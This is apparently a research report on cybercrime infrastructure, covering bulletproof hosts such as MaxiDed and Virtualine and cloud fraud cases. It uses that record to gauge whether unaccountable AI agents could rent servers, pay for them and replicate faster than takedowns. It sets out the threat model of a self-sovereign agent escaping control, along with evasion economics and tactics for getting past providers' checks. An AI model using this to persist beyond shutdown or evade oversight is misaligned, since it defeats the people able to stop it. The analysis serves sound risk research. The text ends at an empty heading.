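# Cybercrime infrastructure as evidence on how porous compute and payment chokepoints are

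## What are compute and payment chokepoints, and why study them through cybercrime?

A chokepoint is a service that an actor must use and whose operator can refuse the actor or cut it off. Anyone who runs software on the internet depends on two kinds, one for computing power ("compute") and one for payments. Compute comes from hosting companies, which rent out servers (computers that stay online day and night), and from cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which do the same on a larger scale and bill by use. Payments go through banks, card networks and payment processors. These companies can all refuse customers, but they all let in some unwanted ones, and porosity is how easily those customers get through.

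Researchers in AI safety care about porosity because of AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Most agents work for a person or company that pays the bills and answers for the results. An agent is unaccountable if no identifiable person answers for its actions, perhaps because its owner released it anonymously or lost control of it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, an agent that earns its own money, spends it on servers and copies itself from one host to the next. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists much the same requirements and reports that, as of August 2025, AI models fell short mainly on identity checks, lasting deployments and realistic security measures.

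One reassuring argument is that such AI agents would not get far because they need computing power and money, and they get both through services that people run. Those people can stop an agent if they notice it and act.

Qu and colleagues accept this for one stage of an agent's development. An agent with its own funds that still runs at a single host, or through a single account tied to an identity, stops when the host shuts it down, however much money it has. They think the argument weakens once the agent can set up copies elsewhere, because it persists as long as it adds copies faster than others remove them. In their view, central control limits how common such agents become but cannot rule them out. Others dispute how long an agent could survive, and much of the dispute depends on things that can be measured, such as how often a provider spots a false customer and how much that customer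 pays to come back.

### Renting a server

To open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a customer gives an email address, chooses a password, enters contact details, accepts the customer agreement, and adds a payment method and billing address. The customer then gives a phone number, and AWS sends it a code. Some applicants also face a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Activation usually takes minutes but can take a day.

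AWS can refuse a customer at any of these steps, and two outside companies can also block the customer. A phone carrier has to supply the number that AWS uses to verify identity and confirm who owns the account, and a bank has to approve the card. Google Cloud, a rival service, asks for a card or other payment method even for a free trial, and in some countries it may also ask people to verify a bank account. It places a temporary hold of up to one dollar on the card. Its reasons for collecting payment details include verifying identity and reducing fraud.

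Google learns very little about the person from the hold itself. It relies on the bank to have verified its customer's identity when it opened the account, a check known as "know your customer" (KYC). Stolen cards are a weakness in this arrangement because the identity the bank checked belongs to the cardholder rather than the person using the card.

Providers also set quotas, which limit how much a customer may rent, and no one else has a say in them. Under AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, the rules for its main server-rental product, a request that would exceed the quota fails. AWS says it limits new accounts to ramp up activity gradually and to prevent huge bills after a sudden spike in use. It advises customers to use at least 90% of a quota on smaller services before asking for more.

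Once a server is running, providers such as Google Cloud monitor it for problems such as leaked passwords and keys, malware, phishing pages and cryptocurrency mining. Google Cloud also has a form for abuse reports, which are complaints to a network's owner that someone is misusing one of its machines. Victims, security researchers and rival networks cannot switch the server off themselves, but they can all report it to someone with the power to do so.

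Suspension is the last step. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, the company can suspend a user, a billing account or a project, which is the container for a customer's servers and data. Grounds include breaches of its terms and, for billing accounts, missed payments and suspected fraud. Everything running under a suspended project or billing account stops. Google normally warns the customer first, but it may skip the warning in a security emergency. The customer can appeal. Getting a billing account back can require documents, which are hard to supply for a customer who signed up under a fake identity.

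A hosting company has suppliers of its own, and each of them can drop it. It may rent space in a datacentre, buy its connection from a larger network and lease its internet addresses from a broker. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025), written for Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and cybercrime, shows that this power can have little effect in practice. Bulletproof hosting is server rental by a company that knowingly ignores or deflects complaints about its customers. In the sort of exchange that Arnold sketches, four companies could refuse service and none does. The datacentre refers the complainant to its tenant, the tenant refers the complainant to the server's owner, and the owner knows nothing about the offending customer beyond an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet, while the network carrier says that it only moves data.

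### Paying by card

The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) describes four institutions between a cardholder and a seller. When a customer rents a server online, for example, the hosting company's payment page sends the card details to a processor, a firm that handles payment data for sellers. The processor forwards the request to the acquiring bank, which is the seller's bank. The request then goes through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank checks that the account can cover the sum, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. The money usually follows within one to three business days. American Express and Discover each act as network, issuing bank and acquiring bank at once.

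These institutions can refuse different things. The issuing bank can decline a single payment. The acquiring bank can turn away a seller by refusing or closing the merchant account the seller needs to accept cards. A processor can also drop a seller. The network decides which banks may issue its cards. An agent that only spends money therefore has to get past the issuing bank. To earn money from customers who pay by card, it also needs an acquiring bank willing to serve it.

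A card payment can also be reversed through a chargeback. If the cardholder disputes a charge and the issuing bank finds against the seller, it takes the money back from the acquiring bank, which in turn charges the seller. An acquiring bank that expects many chargebacks will hold part of the seller's takings in reserve. A hosting company that accepts stolen cards therefore risks losing the revenue, which gives it its own reason to vet new customers carefully. But a chargeback comes only after the cardholder has noticed the charge and complained, and by then the customer may have finished using the server.

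None of this machinery applies when a seller takes cryptocurrency, digital money that the holder controls with a secret key and can send without a bank's approval. Qu and colleagues expect that agents would have to rely on such sellers because an agent has no human identity to show a bank. The only remaining limits on payment are the seller's willingness to deal and any checks made when someone converts ordinary money into cryptocurrency or back.

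### Why criminals are the nearest evidence

Many agents already rent servers lawfully, but we can learn little from them about unaccountable agents. Cloudflare (2026), a company that runs websites and software for others, now lets an agent open an account, buy a web address and put a program online with almost no human steps. However, it still requires a human user who has logged in to the payment company Stripe. Stripe attests to that user's identity, supplies the means of payment and by default caps the agent's spending at $100 a month with any one provider.

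Criminals are much closer to the position of an agent with nobody behind it. They hide who they are and pay with stolen cards or in cryptocurrency. They also expect to lose what they rent, and they plan for it. According to Arnold, most of the bulletproof hosts that Spamhaus tracks now spread their operations over several companies so that losing any one supplier does not shut down the business. When a lease on internet addresses is cancelled, some promptly take out another with a different broker. Companies and police have spent decades trying to keep such people out, and in the process they and academic researchers have collected a good deal of quantitative data.

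Cybercriminals are an imperfect comparison for AI agents. A criminal can show a bank clerk a face and borrow a friend's name, but can also be arrested. An agent has no face, friends or body, though it may work faster and copy itself. The evidence on cybercrime is also skewed, because it comes largely from people who were looking for criminal operations and covers the ones they found. It is still the largest record of what happens when anonymous customers with irregular money try to buy from companies that would rather not serve them.

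### Four measures of porosity

"Porous" is a vague word, and a chokepoint can be porous in one respect and tight in another. Four measures make it more exact:

- Pass rate: the share of unwanted attempts that get through a check.
- Survival time: how long an account, server or payment route lasts before someone cuts it off.
- Replacement cost: the money and work it takes to restore what was lost.
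- Scale ceiling: the size beyond which others notice an operation, or it runs out of supply.

An invented example shows how pass rate, replacement cost and survival time are related. A fraudster makes 100 attempts to open accounts at a hosting company under false names, and 20 succeed, so the pass rate is 20%. Each attempt costs $3 in materials and labour, and it takes five attempts on average to get one account, so the replacement cost is $15. The company closes a false account after five days on average. A fraudster who runs ten servers, each on its own account, must therefore replace two accounts a day. That costs $30 a day, or $3 per server, on top of the rent. If each server brings in more than its rent plus $3 a day, the business can go on indefinitely, and the account closures only add to its costs. Halving either the pass rate or the survival time would double that added cost.

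Now suppose that at around 50 servers the company's staff spot a pattern and close every account at once. This scale ceiling differs from the other three because paying a little more per account does not raise it. The example also illustrates the race that Qu and colleagues describe between new copies and takedowns. Survival time determines how fast copies disappear, while pass rate, replacement cost and income determine how fast new ones can appear.

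Researchers have measured prices for one small part of this, the phone code at sign-up. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of getting a fake account past that check in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which presents the results, gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. When they tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts themselves, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another.

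The phone check therefore has a replacement cost of cents or a few dollars, and its pass rate depends heavily on the supplier. The ceiling appears to be high, since sellers list millions of verifications for Britain and the United States. The listings don't show survival time, which is how long an account lasts after passing the check. The prices also cover only the phone check, and a cloud account needs a working means of payment as well. Such gaps are normal. A bank can count the fraudulent payments it declined without knowing what the thieves paid for the cards, and police who seize a server may never learn how many applications its owner made before one succeeded. This report therefore uses each body of evidence for whichever of the four measures it covers.

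### Small customers and large ones

The same chokepoint can be porous to a small user and tight for a large one, and cloud companies design their services that way. Google Cloud gives a newcomer with a valid card $300 of credit to spend over 91 days. During the trial, the customer cannot add GPUs, the graphics chips that run most large AI models, cannot request a higher quota and may not mine cryptocurrency. Cloudflare is even more open to small users, offering temporary accounts that let any agent put a program online in seconds. A company can tolerate a little abuse by small accounts, but it would lose many future customers if it vetted every newcomer closely.

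Paying does not lift the limits at once. In *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, a post on a Google developer forum, a paying customer reported a quota of zero for one type of Nvidia chip. The request form gave the range for a new value as "between 0 and 0" and cited the customer's usage history. This is one person's experience, but it fits Google Cloud's stated policy that quotas differ between projects and may rise as a customer uses the service over time.

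When a provider raises an account's limits as it builds a history, the scale an attacker can reach depends on how long the account survives. An account that lasts a week never earns a large allowance, however cheap it is to replace. Attackers can get round this by running a hundred small accounts, if the provider fails to see that they share an owner, or by breaking into an established customer's account, which gives them that customer's limits. Google Cloud notes that unauthorised cryptocurrency mining usually follows this kind of break-in.

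How much the ceiling matters to an AI agent depends on what it has to rent. An agent that runs its own large model needs GPUs, which new accounts may not get at all. But if it uses a model hosted by another company, it can run on a very small server, and that company becomes a chokepoint too.

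## How do hosting companies that ignore abuse complaints stay online?

In the 2000s the best-known bulletproof hosts, such as the Russian Business Network and McColo, ran their own networks. This made them easy to find, because an unusually large share of the traffic from their addresses was criminal. Other companies could block the whole network without affecting many legitimate users, and carriers could refuse to connect to it (de-peering).

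Most bulletproof hosts have since switched to renting machines from legitimate providers, alongside ordinary customers, and subletting them to criminals. Police have seized the records of two disreputable hosts, one that worked this way and one that still ran its own network, and researchers have used those records to study both businesses.

### From rogue networks to sublet addresses

A regional registry gives a provider a large block of internet addresses, and the provider can assign smaller blocks, called sub-allocations, to its customers. The provider should record each customer's name in Whois, the public register of who holds which addresses. Many providers also run reseller programmes, in which a customer, who can be one person with a billing program, leases servers in bulk at a discount and finds their own clients.

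*Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of how bulletproof hosts use these arrangements. It used Whois records to find who managed about 30,000 addresses that a commercial blacklist had flagged over three days in July 2016. Providers managed 19.7% of the addresses directly, and the other 80.3% lay in sub-allocations. Clients of the providers ran 43% of those sub-allocations. Only 50 of the addresses, or 0.17%, belonged to networks with a bad enough reputation to count as bulletproof. The blacklist also covered botnets, so some of the addresses probably belonged to honest customers whose machines had been hacked. The figures therefore show that the abuse almost never came from rogue networks, but they don't show how much of it came from customers of bulletproof hosts.

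The researchers applied to two providers under an invented name to see how carefully they vet resellers. Both accepted within days. One checked the phone number by text message, and the other held a phone call that was mostly a sales pitch. The cheaper lease cost $79 a month for a server and a small block of addresses. Neither provider made a serious attempt to find out who the customer was, though two applications are too few to estimate how often providers accept fake names.

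When a bulletproof host operates on a legitimate provider's network, outsiders can't block the whole network without cutting off the provider's honest customers. They have to block individual addresses, and the host moves its clients to new ones. Alrwais and colleagues found that some clients' web domains survived this way for up to 12 months.

So they looked for bad blocks of addresses that providers had sublet, which are larger than a single address and smaller than a network. They trained a program on blocks known to be good or bad, using features such as how quickly domain names came and went. In tests it found 98% of the bad blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were innocent. When they ran a more cautious version over nine months of records, it flagged 39,000 blocks across 3,200 networks. The method depends on providers honestly recording which blocks they sublet, and on bulletproof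 hosts being resellers.

### MaxiDed: a marketplace for disposable servers

Both assumptions failed for MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. The police arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator, and seized its internal database. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed those records, which run from January 2011 to the takedown. It found few inconsistencies between the database and a police wiretap, archived copies of MaxiDed's website and suppliers' prices.

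MaxiDed, registered in Dominica, ran a server marketplace but had no network or IP addresses of its own. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers that they could rent from ordinary hosting companies, and stated which kinds of abuse each server allowed. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server and passed it on. MaxiDed found the customers, handled the money and kept 20% of the price, leaving the merchants to deal with the hosting companies. Customers thought they were dealing with MaxiDed alone.

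The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-allowing servers that MaxiDed sold, but they were a weak chokepoint because the merchants could have turned to several hundred others. Noroozian and colleagues also checked how many of the servers Alrwais and colleagues' method could have caught. In a sample from 22 reputable suppliers, the ones most likely to keep their Whois entries up to date, only 24% of the servers had a sub-allocation on record, and none of the entries pointed to MaxiDed. Most of the merchants seem to have bought servers as ordinary retail customers, so there was no sub-allocation to record.

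Supply never limited MaxiDed's size. If anything did, it was the number of criminals who wanted to rent from it. Over seven years, its merchants offered 14,931 server packages that explicitly allowed abuse, and about 80% of them never sold. About 6,800 customers bought something, and two-thirds of them bought at least one server that allowed abuse. At its peak, MaxiDed had 1,620 servers running, including those that didn't explicitly allow abuse.

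Providers also charged little extra to allow abuse. The median price of a dedicated server was $146 a month with abuse allowed and $95 without. For a virtual server, which is a share of a physical machine, it was $35 with abuse allowed and $25 without. Only the riskiest activities cost much more. The median package that let customers fake the source address of their traffic cost $174 a month, 3.5 times the median for packages that allowed no abuse. Faking the source address is a technique used in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic to knock it offline.

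At these prices, customers got little protection. They paid in advance and got no refund if the supplier shut a server down early. MaxiDed asked one customer for a $300 "abuse fee" to turn a suspended server back on. Customers dealt with the risk by renting for short periods and treating servers as disposable. The median lease was 91 days for servers that allowed no abuse and 31 days for the riskiest group.

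Abuse complaints led MaxiDed's suppliers to shut down only 2,656 of its 14,256 servers, or 19%, before the lease ended. The rate was about the same in the riskiest group, where customers who lost a server lost a median of six days, worth about $34 at $174 a month. Even servers that supposedly allowed no abuse had a 16% chance of an early shutdown, because some customers bought the cheaper package and broke the rules. The most successful blacklist checked for 2016 had flagged only 85 of the 985 addresses that MaxiDed's customers used that year.

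MaxiDed had more trouble with payments. It tried 23 payment methods and dropped eight of them. PayPal became much harder to use during 2015, and MaxiDed gave it up in early 2018. WebMoney, an online payment service, worked throughout and brought in $1.49 million. Bitcoin brought in $1.32 million and was catching up fast when the police arrived. MaxiDed had also added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that WebMoney could once have cut off much of MaxiDed's income, but that the move to cryptocurrency had made this much less effective. They did not study how easily exchanges could have blocked the Bitcoin payments.

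MaxiDed made little money. Its revenue over the seven years was $3.4 million, and after paying merchants and suppliers it had about $280,000 left to cover staff, offices and equipment. It lost money in 2017 and in the part of 2018 before the takedown.

Noroozian and colleagues considered several ways to disrupt MaxiDed. Pressing suppliers to drop it would probably have failed because there were so many. Removing the two merchants who accounted for 89% of the packages that allowed abuse would have hurt the business, but nobody outside the company could see that they existed. The remaining options were to take down the platform itself, which works but is hard to repeat, or to raise its costs. Its margins were so thin that it might not have survived even a small increase. A credible threat of prosecution could raise costs by forcing the operators, who had been advertising on the open web, to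 work in secret.

The same records weaken the argument about thin margins. MaxiDed's operators also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed and never paid the roughly $400,000 it owed. DepFile made $4.4 million in profit between 2013 and 2018. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that MaxiDed may have been worth more to its owners as a source of cheap, low-risk servers than as a business. If so, higher costs might not have closed MaxiDed, because the owners could have covered its losses with DepFile's profits.

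### Which complaints does a host act on?

The other set of records comes from a Dutch company that had its own datacentre and network. Researchers, police and journalists had called it bulletproof for years. It changed its name several times and moved its registration to the Seychelles. In September 2020 Dutch financial investigators raided it and copied its records. *Tickets to Hide*, presented by Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg in February 2026, uses those records to examine what happened to the complaints the company received, but doesn't name the company.

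They collected 1,309,540 abuse reports from August 2011 to September 2020 and sorted them by keyword into types of abuse. They then searched the company's customer system for notifications that passed a complaint on to the client responsible. They found 9,227 and matched them to reports about the same internet address, mostly from the two weeks before. One notification could answer many reports, and in all 34,240 reports, or 2.6%, led to a notification.

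| Type of abuse | Reports | Share that led to a notification | Median time to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material and other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Botnet control and denial-of-service attacks | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 68 hours |
| Port scanning and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 47 hours |
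| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 124 hours |

Copyright complaints, which make up 77% of the reports, pull the overall rate down. Without them it is 9.7%. Even that overstates how often the company acted, because it counts notifications, which only tell the client that someone has complained and which the client may ignore. The researchers also assumed that the company had acted whenever they were unsure. They found only four clients that the company cut off for abuse in nine years, all over denial-of-service attacks. One client drew more than 18,000 reports of malware, phishing and password guessing and kept its account. The company never cut off a client over child abuse material, although it suggested parting ways with one, and police once forced it to close a client's website.

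Who was complaining and what they could do to the company mattered more than the type of abuse. Industry guidelines give spam low priority, well below botnets, but because of Spamhaus, spam reports were more likely to lead to a notification.

Spamhaus publishes a list of addresses that send spam, and many email systems reject mail from them. Spamhaus first lists the offending address and tells the network's owner. If the spam continues, it can list the surrounding addresses and eventually the whole network. By then honest customers can't send email either, and they complain to the host or ask for new addresses. In December 2011, the hosting company told a client that it had not cared about the first listings and was acting only because Spamhaus had now listed all its addresses. The company passed on 60% of Spamhaus's reports about spam and 84% of its reports about botnets. In botnet cases,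 clients had six hours to fix the problem before an automatic suspension. But the company also sometimes offered clients a temporary way to keep sending mail through unlisted addresses.

Outsiders could also put pressure on the company through its network links. Level 3, a large carrier that exchanged traffic with the company, forwarded complaints about the company's users, which led it to send 93 notifications. Bijmans and colleagues think the company was probably afraid of losing the connection. The company also acted quickly against clients whose denial-of-service attacks were slowing its own network, a problem it could detect without any complaint.

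Police and politicians had the most effect on how the company handled reports of child abuse material. It passed on 66% of these reports in 2019 and 85% in 2020, when the Dutch justice ministry was pressing hosting companies to act. It also set up a website for takedown requests, and 94% of the reports submitted there led to a notification. It apologised to clients for these notices and explained that the authorities required them.

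Ordinary complainants could not make a comparable threat. The researchers traced at least 57,562 reports to Fail2Ban, a program that can send complaints automatically after repeated failed logins, and these reports rarely had any effect. One anti-piracy firm sent 126,085 complaints and got four notifications. The company did take the Dutch copyright watchdog BREIN seriously, and told clients that it could not risk trouble with "these people".

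Hosts sometimes respond to complaints even without a threat. Netcraft, which finds phishing pages and tries to get them taken down, could not cut off anyone's connection, yet 72% of its phishing reports led to a notification. Bijmans and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the reports, which Netcraft checks carefully and fills with detail. Netcraft also monitors each page until it disappears. A host that wants to do as little as possible may still find it easier to forward a clear complaint than to keep receiving it.

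Bijmans and colleagues warn against applying these rates to other hosts. The data come from one company, which had probably deleted some of its emails. But the reasons for its behaviour should apply to other hosts that own their networks, since they all need working addresses and connections. They apply much less to a business like MaxiDed, because when Spamhaus lists an address that MaxiDed's customers are using, the supplier that owns the address is harmed, and MaxiDed's merchants can go to another supplier. Moving from rogue networks to rented servers therefore weakened the pressures that worked best on the Dutch company.

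After the raid, the company stayed in business. In 2025 it was still operating with a similar reputation, and its network was still on Spamhaus's blocklist. The Dutch authorities have not announced the outcome of their investigation.

### Indictments and sanctions in 2025 and 2026

Governments have since acted more often against bulletproof hosts and the people who run them. The most prominent target was Media Land, a Russian host that prosecutors say was run from an office in St Petersburg. The United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on it in November 2025, and the European Union followed in July 2026. A day later American prosecutors unsealed an indictment that a grand jury had returned in December 2024. The indictment charges Alexander Volosovik, two other Russians and two hosting companies with conspiracy to commit computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, according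 to the US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*. Prosecutors put the victims' losses at more than $62 million. The investigation had taken seven years, and arrests are unlikely while the accused stay in Russia.

By the time the indictment became public, Volosovik had already dropped out of sight for a different reason. Intel 471, a security company that had long tracked him as "yalishanda", describes what happened in *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026). In late April 2026, a customer complained on a criminal forum that his service had been down for days, and the forum banned him. A Russian court record from the same month shows that he was appealing against house arrest in a payment fraud case.

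This let Intel 471 see what happens to a bulletproof host when its operator disappears. Before the shutdown, Intel 471 had counted 2,240 active customer domains on the service, which rented machines from 19 hosting companies. In June, some two months after Volosovik vanished, 1,439 of those domains were still active, and 1,156, about half of the original total, still led to machines that Intel 471 had linked to him. Someone else may have been maintaining the machines, or they may have kept running without an operator.

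It is harder to say how many customers the disruption drove away, because criminal domains often have short lives and Intel 471 does not say how many would have gone offline in a normal two months. Some of the surviving domains moved to well-known companies, with 84 going to Cloudflare, more than to any other new host. This suggests that some criminals would rather risk detection at a mainstream company than stay with an underground one.

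New sellers soon appeared. One, who had apparently resold Volosovik's service, launched a replacement at $80 per domain name and advertised it as more reliable than older services at the same price. Intel 471 concludes that the recent arrests, sanctions and seizures have broken up the market without removing the demand. It expects the newcomers to be less careful at first, which may make them easier to catch.

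Sanctions alone can be easy to evade if the servers stay in place. Martin (2026) reports in *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* that after the European Union sanctioned another host, Stark Industries, a different company took over its infrastructure. In May 2026, Dutch police arrested two men in that case and seized 800 servers.

### Virtualine and the limits of a domain seizure

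On 27 October 2026, American authorities announced that they had seized virtualine.net, the website of a bulletproof host called Virtualine. Virtualine had advertised openly on criminal forums, saying in one post that customers could use it for all illegal activities except terrorism and "child contents". It also sold a protection plan. If a customer attracted an official police request, Virtualine would move their servers to a shell company and switch them back on.

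Prosecutors say that Virtualine did not keep to its own rules. The US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes a forum that sold sexual images of children and adults. Virtualine began hosting the forum in about December 2025 and, from January, received warnings about it from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a victim's lawyer. Virtualine kept the forum online and helped its owners build a second site. The Dutch company had responded to similar pressure by forwarding complaints, but its datacentre was in a country whose police could raid it.

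TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that in 2026 the hosting provider Virtualine received almost a fifth of the illicit money sent to the bulletproof hosts TRM tracks (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). Nearly 44% of the direct payments to Virtualine that TRM could attribute came from a Russian drug marketplace. Several ransomware groups, which lock or steal victims' data and demand money for it, also paid Virtualine.

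A domain is a name that leads visitors to a server. When the authorities seize one, they can send its visitors elsewhere, in this case to a seizure notice. New customers can no longer find the shop at its usual domain, and existing ones can't order or pay there. The operator also loses a name it has spent years advertising. But the servers behind the shop keep running, and so do the customers' servers, which have their own addresses and domain names. The operator keeps its money, suppliers and customer list, and can tell those customers about a new website.

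According to the Department of Justice's announcement, Virtualine was still hosting the second site "to this day". The authorities did not name the operators or announce any charges against them. TRM Labs warned that a seized domain does not prove that the operator has stopped working or that customers have lost their servers.

Police went much further in the operation against MaxiDed, seizing its internal systems and arresting the two men who allegedly ran it. But Noroozian and colleagues point out that its merchants probably lost little more than the money MaxiDed owed them, and that they could take their servers to another marketplace.

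## How well do mainstream cloud providers catch fraudulent customers?

Unlike bulletproof hosts, which want criminals as customers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have good reason to avoid them, because a customer who signs up under a false name usually leaves without paying. Fraudsters mainly get access to large cloud providers by opening new accounts with stolen cards or false details, signing up for free trials in bulk, or taking over a paying customer's account.

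Different controls should stop false customers, free-trial abuse and account takeovers. Identity and payment checks should catch false customers at sign-up, and quotas should keep losses small when those checks fail. For free trials, the provider relies on distinguishing people from programs and capping the value of each trial. These controls do little against a takeover, because the account belongs to a real customer with a good payment record. The provider has to protect the login and notice when usage changes.

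### Customers who never meant to pay

In late 2017 a Singaporean, Ho Jun Jia, opened an AWS account in the name of Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. Ho had obtained Merrill's details through a dark web forum and taken control of his American Express account. He used AWS to mine cryptocurrency, which earns new coins in exchange for heavy computation. According to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022), he ran up a bill of about $5.2 million at AWS by January 2018, and one of roughly $250,000 at Google.

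For a short time Ho was one of AWS's largest customers by data usage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. Prosecutors said he had tricked providers into raising his limits and deferring his bills, and that Merrill's financial staff had paid some of the charges before anyone spotted the fraud. AWS went on serving him after a bill for $1.8 million went unpaid. It suspended the account in January 2018, after repeatedly emailing "Merrill" about payment without success, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024). Ho also tried AWS under another man's name but got only $21 worth of computing. A Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

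In 2021 an American, Charles Parks, defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million of computing in eight months, also to mine cryptocurrency. DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* identifies the providers as probably AWS, which lost $2.5 million, and Microsoft, which lost over $969,000. Parks made little effort to hide his identity. He used several names, but some of his email addresses belonged to companies he ran, such as MultiMillionaire LLC. According to the US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, he told one provider that he was building an online training business for 10,000 simultaneous students. The providers raised his limits and, like Ho's providers, let him postpone his bills.

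Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that Parks allegedly set up five accounts at one provider. Twice, after the provider suspended an account for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity", he was using a new one within a day. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

Both men got through the checks at sign-up, but the more serious failure came later, when the providers raised the quotas that should have limited the damage. The men were stopped largely because they hadn't paid their bills. Cloud companies usually charge after use, so a customer can consume a great deal before missing a payment, and both men had persuaded their providers to wait even longer. How long their accounts lasted therefore depended as much on credit terms as on fraud detection. Prosecutors tend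 to pick large cases, though, and many frauds may end more like Ho's second attempt, in which he took $21 and which is on record only because he had also taken $5.2 million.

### What a dollar of stolen computing earns

Mining turns computing directly into cryptocurrency with a market price, so court records in these cases can show both the provider's loss and the thief's income. When a thief instead uses a stolen server to send spam or host phishing pages, it is hard to tell how much of the income came from that server.

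Parks mined about $970,000 worth of cryptocurrency with $3.5 million of computing. Averaged over eight months, that is about $120,000 of income from $440,000 of computing a month. A customer who paid the bill would have lost 72 cents on the dollar, so heavy mining on rented cloud servers suggests that somebody else is paying.

Ho's yield looks similar. He mined 1,468 units of the cryptocurrency Ether and sold 203 of them for about S$350,000. At that price, everything he mined would have been worth S$2.5 million, or 34 cents for every dollar of the S$7.5 million bill.

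If an account runs up a $1,000 bill before the provider suspends it, the fraudster earns about $280 at Parks's rate, and makes a profit as long as the next account costs less than that. Getting past a phone check costs cents or a few dollars, which is too little to deter the fraudster. To make the fraud unprofitable, the provider has to suspend accounts sooner or make the rest of a false identity, including the card, much more expensive.

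The rate changes with the price of the coins, and nobody has been able to mine Ether since September 2022, when the currency switched to a system that doesn't use mining. The rate also understates what the computing is worth to a thief who wants to run a particular program, such as an AI model, and who would get the full dollar's worth.

### Free trials by the thousand

A free trial yields much less per account, so abusers need many accounts. In a campaign that researchers call PurpleUrchin, a group based in South Africa mined cryptocurrency on free and trial accounts at several companies, including GitHub, where programmers store and test code, and Heroku, which runs web applications for its customers. The security company Sysdig, which exposed the campaign in October 2022, had found just over 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at a third service, according to TechRadar's *Free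 cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining*.

Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's own data. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reports more than 130,000 accounts, of which 100,723 were at Heroku. Sysdig had therefore seen only about 2% of them. The data also showed that the group had been active since August 2019, three years before it was exposed. Its account creation at GitHub peaked after the exposure, in November 2022, at three to five new accounts a minute.

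The sign-up checks failed, but the caps on each account held up better. Sysdig estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month. The group also gave fake or stolen card details for some accounts and left bills unpaid, but one of the largest balances Unit 42 found was only $190, though it suspects others were larger. At Parks's rate, $15 of computing would earn about $4. Free accounts probably earn less because they come with ordinary processors, so the business works only if opening an account costs almost nothing.

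It is harder to say how long the accounts lasted. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions*, which carries Sysdig's analysis, found that the group created and used each GitHub project within a day or two. Some projects then disappeared, but Sysdig couldn't tell whether GitHub had removed them or the group had deleted them after using up the free allowance.

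Providers mostly report how many fraudulent attempts they stopped, but calculating a pass rate also requires the number that got through. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that the company blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-ups an hour between April 2024 and April 2025, and stopped $4 billion of attempted fraud. If Microsoft's filters missed one attempt in 10,000, they would let in about 160 false accounts an hour, or 1.4 million a year.

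Many fraudulent accounts certainly got through in the past. ITPro's *Microsoft just disrupted a cyber crime group behind 750 million fraudulent accounts* describes a group that sold ready-made false accounts to other criminals. According to ITPro, criminals needed more of these accounts because companies had become better at closing them. But an ordinary Microsoft account doesn't by itself allow anyone to rent a server, so the 750 million figure isn't a count of cloud customers.

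Free credits can now also buy access to AI models, which people resell. *Free tokens for sale*, a 2026 study by the login software company Okta, describes a reseller that claimed to pool AWS accounts with welcome credits of $100 each. It charged customers 5–15% of the official price for Anthropic's models, so each $100 credit would bring in $5 to $15. The reseller had left its user count, 881, open to the public.

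Another reseller, also with fewer than 1,000 users, said it relied on credits for start-ups, which are much larger. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers between $25,000 and $100,000. Start-ups have to apply for Anthropic's credits, so a false applicant should face more scrutiny than someone opening a trial account, though Okta doesn't establish how the reseller got its credits. Okta thinks Chinese-language resellers operate on a much larger scale than these two.

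### Break-ins to paying accounts

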